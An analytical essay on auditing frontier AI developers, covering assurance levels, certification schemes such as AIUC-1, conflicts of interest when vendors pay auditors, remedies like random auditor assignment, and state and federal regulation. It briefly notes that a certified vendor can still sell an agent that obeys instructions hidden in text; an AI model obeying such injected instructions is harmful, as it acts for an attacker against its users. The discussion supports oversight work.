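Readers need a way to distinguish a week of tests from an eleven-week audit inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which classify audits by how much the auditors must take on trust. The last column of the table states what a customer could reasonably believe at each level.

| Level | How the auditors work | What the result would justify believing |
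|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They examine a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company | The system behaved as reported, provided the company's information was accurate and complete |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the company as a whole | The main claims hold across the company, unless somebody concealed something on purpose |
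| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted | Concealing a serious problem would have been difficult |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out deception large enough to matter | The claims hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditors |

To check a developer's claim that none of its training machines can reach the internet, auditors at the first level might study the network plan and test the cluster that the company shows them. At the second level, they would pick the clusters themselves, interview engineers and read the incident records. At the fourth, they would also have to know that the company had no machines missing from the list. Proving that there are no unlisted machines is much harder than testing the listed ones, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They recommend the first level, which matched best practice in early 2026, for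 frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

METR's work at Anthropic was in some respects closer to the second level, since it lasted for weeks and drew on company-wide data, but it answered only a few questions. The level also describes METR's own grounds for confidence. Readers of the redacted version have weaker grounds, so an audit report should state the level separately for the auditors and the public.

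As with the Common Criteria, a higher level doesn't mean better security. Levels also don't last indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

The proposal has more than forty authors, including staff of METR, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, whose own standard is discussed below. Several of their employers would gain from more auditing, which is a reason to examine the part about incentives closely, though it doesn't mean the levels are wrong.

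### Who pays for the certificate

Available certificates differ considerably in what they examine. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public register called STAR for AI. The first level requires a company to answer a questionnaire about its own controls, and the second also requires an outside auditor's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. Because that standard covers management procedures, a vendor can meet it and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in text.

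AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, addresses the wholesaler's problem more directly. It calls for repeated adversarial testing by an outside party as well as a document review. The company also arranges insurance for certified agents. A buyer shown an AIUC-1 certificate should still ask for the raw attack counts and the date.

In both schemes the vendor picks and pays the auditor. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, objected to the same arrangement in the Common Criteria. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, he argued, largely from experience and anecdote, that vendors look for the laboratory that will give them the easiest time, and that laboratories know it.

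*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), by Benjamin Edelman, examined a similar market, privacy seals for websites. It compared sites with and without a seal, using independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A rival seal with stricter requirements did not have this problem. Edelman argued that dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal, so they buy one that is easy to get. His figures don't separate the effect of payment from that of lax checks. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases.

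In March 2026 attackers put malware that steals passwords and keys into LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to many different AI models. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM's maker had obtained two security certifications through Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. Days earlier, an anonymous accuser had alleged that Delve was producing fake evidence of compliance, which Delve denied. The malware doesn't prove that anybody faked LiteLLM's audit, since neither certification guarantees that an attack will fail. Either way, the certifications were not a good reason for customers to skip checking new versions of the software.

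Reformers have four main answers to the incentive problem.

The first is accreditation, in which a higher body approves auditors and can withdraw that approval. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK Accreditation Service to certify firms that meet requirements drawn up with AISI's help. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it has a poorer record against lenient ones. Governments had already licensed the laboratories that Anderson complained about. To catch lenient auditors, an accrediting body would have to repeat some audits itself and compare the results.

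If auditors were liable for careless audits, customers who relied on those audits could sue them. This risk should make auditors more thorough, but it may also make them fill their reports with disclaimers or refuse the riskiest clients if there is no agreed standard for a competent attack test. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow established best practice, but this would work only where such practice exists.

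An insurer that covers theft through an AI agent has a financial reason to assess the agent's security accurately, because it stands to lose money if it certifies a weak one. But it has no stake in losses that exceed the policy's limit or that the policy excludes. AI also makes such losses hard to spread. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies for €100,000 each and all their agents run on the same model, a single new attack could in principle produce €100 million in claims in a week. Some insurers would rather exclude AI altogether, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly whether to allow this.

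Assigning auditors at random has the best experimental support. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested it on audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the old system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

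The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Pollution measurements are also easier to repeat than tests of resistance to attack. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, whereas few organisations can examine a frontier developer. The method would suit ordinary products better. For AI agents that process invoices, a scheme could assign each vendor one of twenty qualified testing firms at random, pay the firm from a common fund and have a second firm repeat one test in ten.

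An auditor that charges no fee can still depend on the companies it audits. METR is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments by August 2026, but it needs companies to give it access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually frank about how this dependence affected the work. Any company could withdraw without public disclosure, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

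Still, METR has criticized a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. Anthropic later gave METR more access. One company's tolerance of criticism is encouraging, but different management could end the arrangement without explanation.

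Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria that rule out evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally. It names Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. A consultancy that earns money by installing a developer's models is an awkward choice to judge them, though Accenture may well do honest work. It should publish how much that business is worth to it.

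### Shared practice or compulsory audits

Governments disagree about whether to write binding requirements now. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute plans to work out good practice with developers first, without seeking to mandate anything, and thinks this could later inform formal standards. It reasons that AI has advanced faster than several of the methods for managing its risks, and that some of those risks now arise while a model is still in training. An international network of such institutes, with ten members including the European Union, completed its first guidance on good practice only in July.

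This order has much in its favor. A standard written in 2024 would probably have concentrated on tests before release, but the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing. Auditors also can't apply methods that nobody has written, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, found the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions far less developed than the plan to override state laws.

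Shared practice depends on companies continuing to cooperate, and recent American commitments do little to secure that. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both the Accord and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities between the White House and leading companies are voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Joint Commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open. Under such arrangements, a company can usually choose a lenient evaluator, narrow the questions or stop cooperating.

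California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain, with companies designing their own safeguards and the government able to check their claims. The report expects California to need a stronger body of evaluators before it can check those claims effectively. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

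California issued executive order N-9-26 in September 2026, and its efforts now include registering auditors. By then the legislature was also advancing SB 813, a bill on "independent verification organisations", according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. An early version would have given developers that passed verification some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a strong incentive to get verified and an equally strong one to find a lenient verifier, so the choice of auditor would matter even more.

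Calls for mandatory testing now come from inside the industry too. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for governments to be required to test the most advanced models before release, alongside the developer's own tests and independent assessment, with more outside scrutiny where the risk is higher. Microsoft sells other companies' models to its customers and would benefit if governments tested them first, but the 17-day wait that Britain's testers faced supports its case.

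A law could resolve much of the disagreement by separating the duty to undergo an examination from the contents of the examination. Nobody yet knows which attack test a developer should have to pass in 2028, so a legislature could leave the tests to the institutes. But it is already clear that a developer should not be able to choose its own examiner, withdraw silently once the findings turn bad, or hide that it made redactions, and a legislature could prohibit all three now. The duty would have to start with the handful of frontier companies, because there are too few competent auditors to examine anyone else to the same depth.
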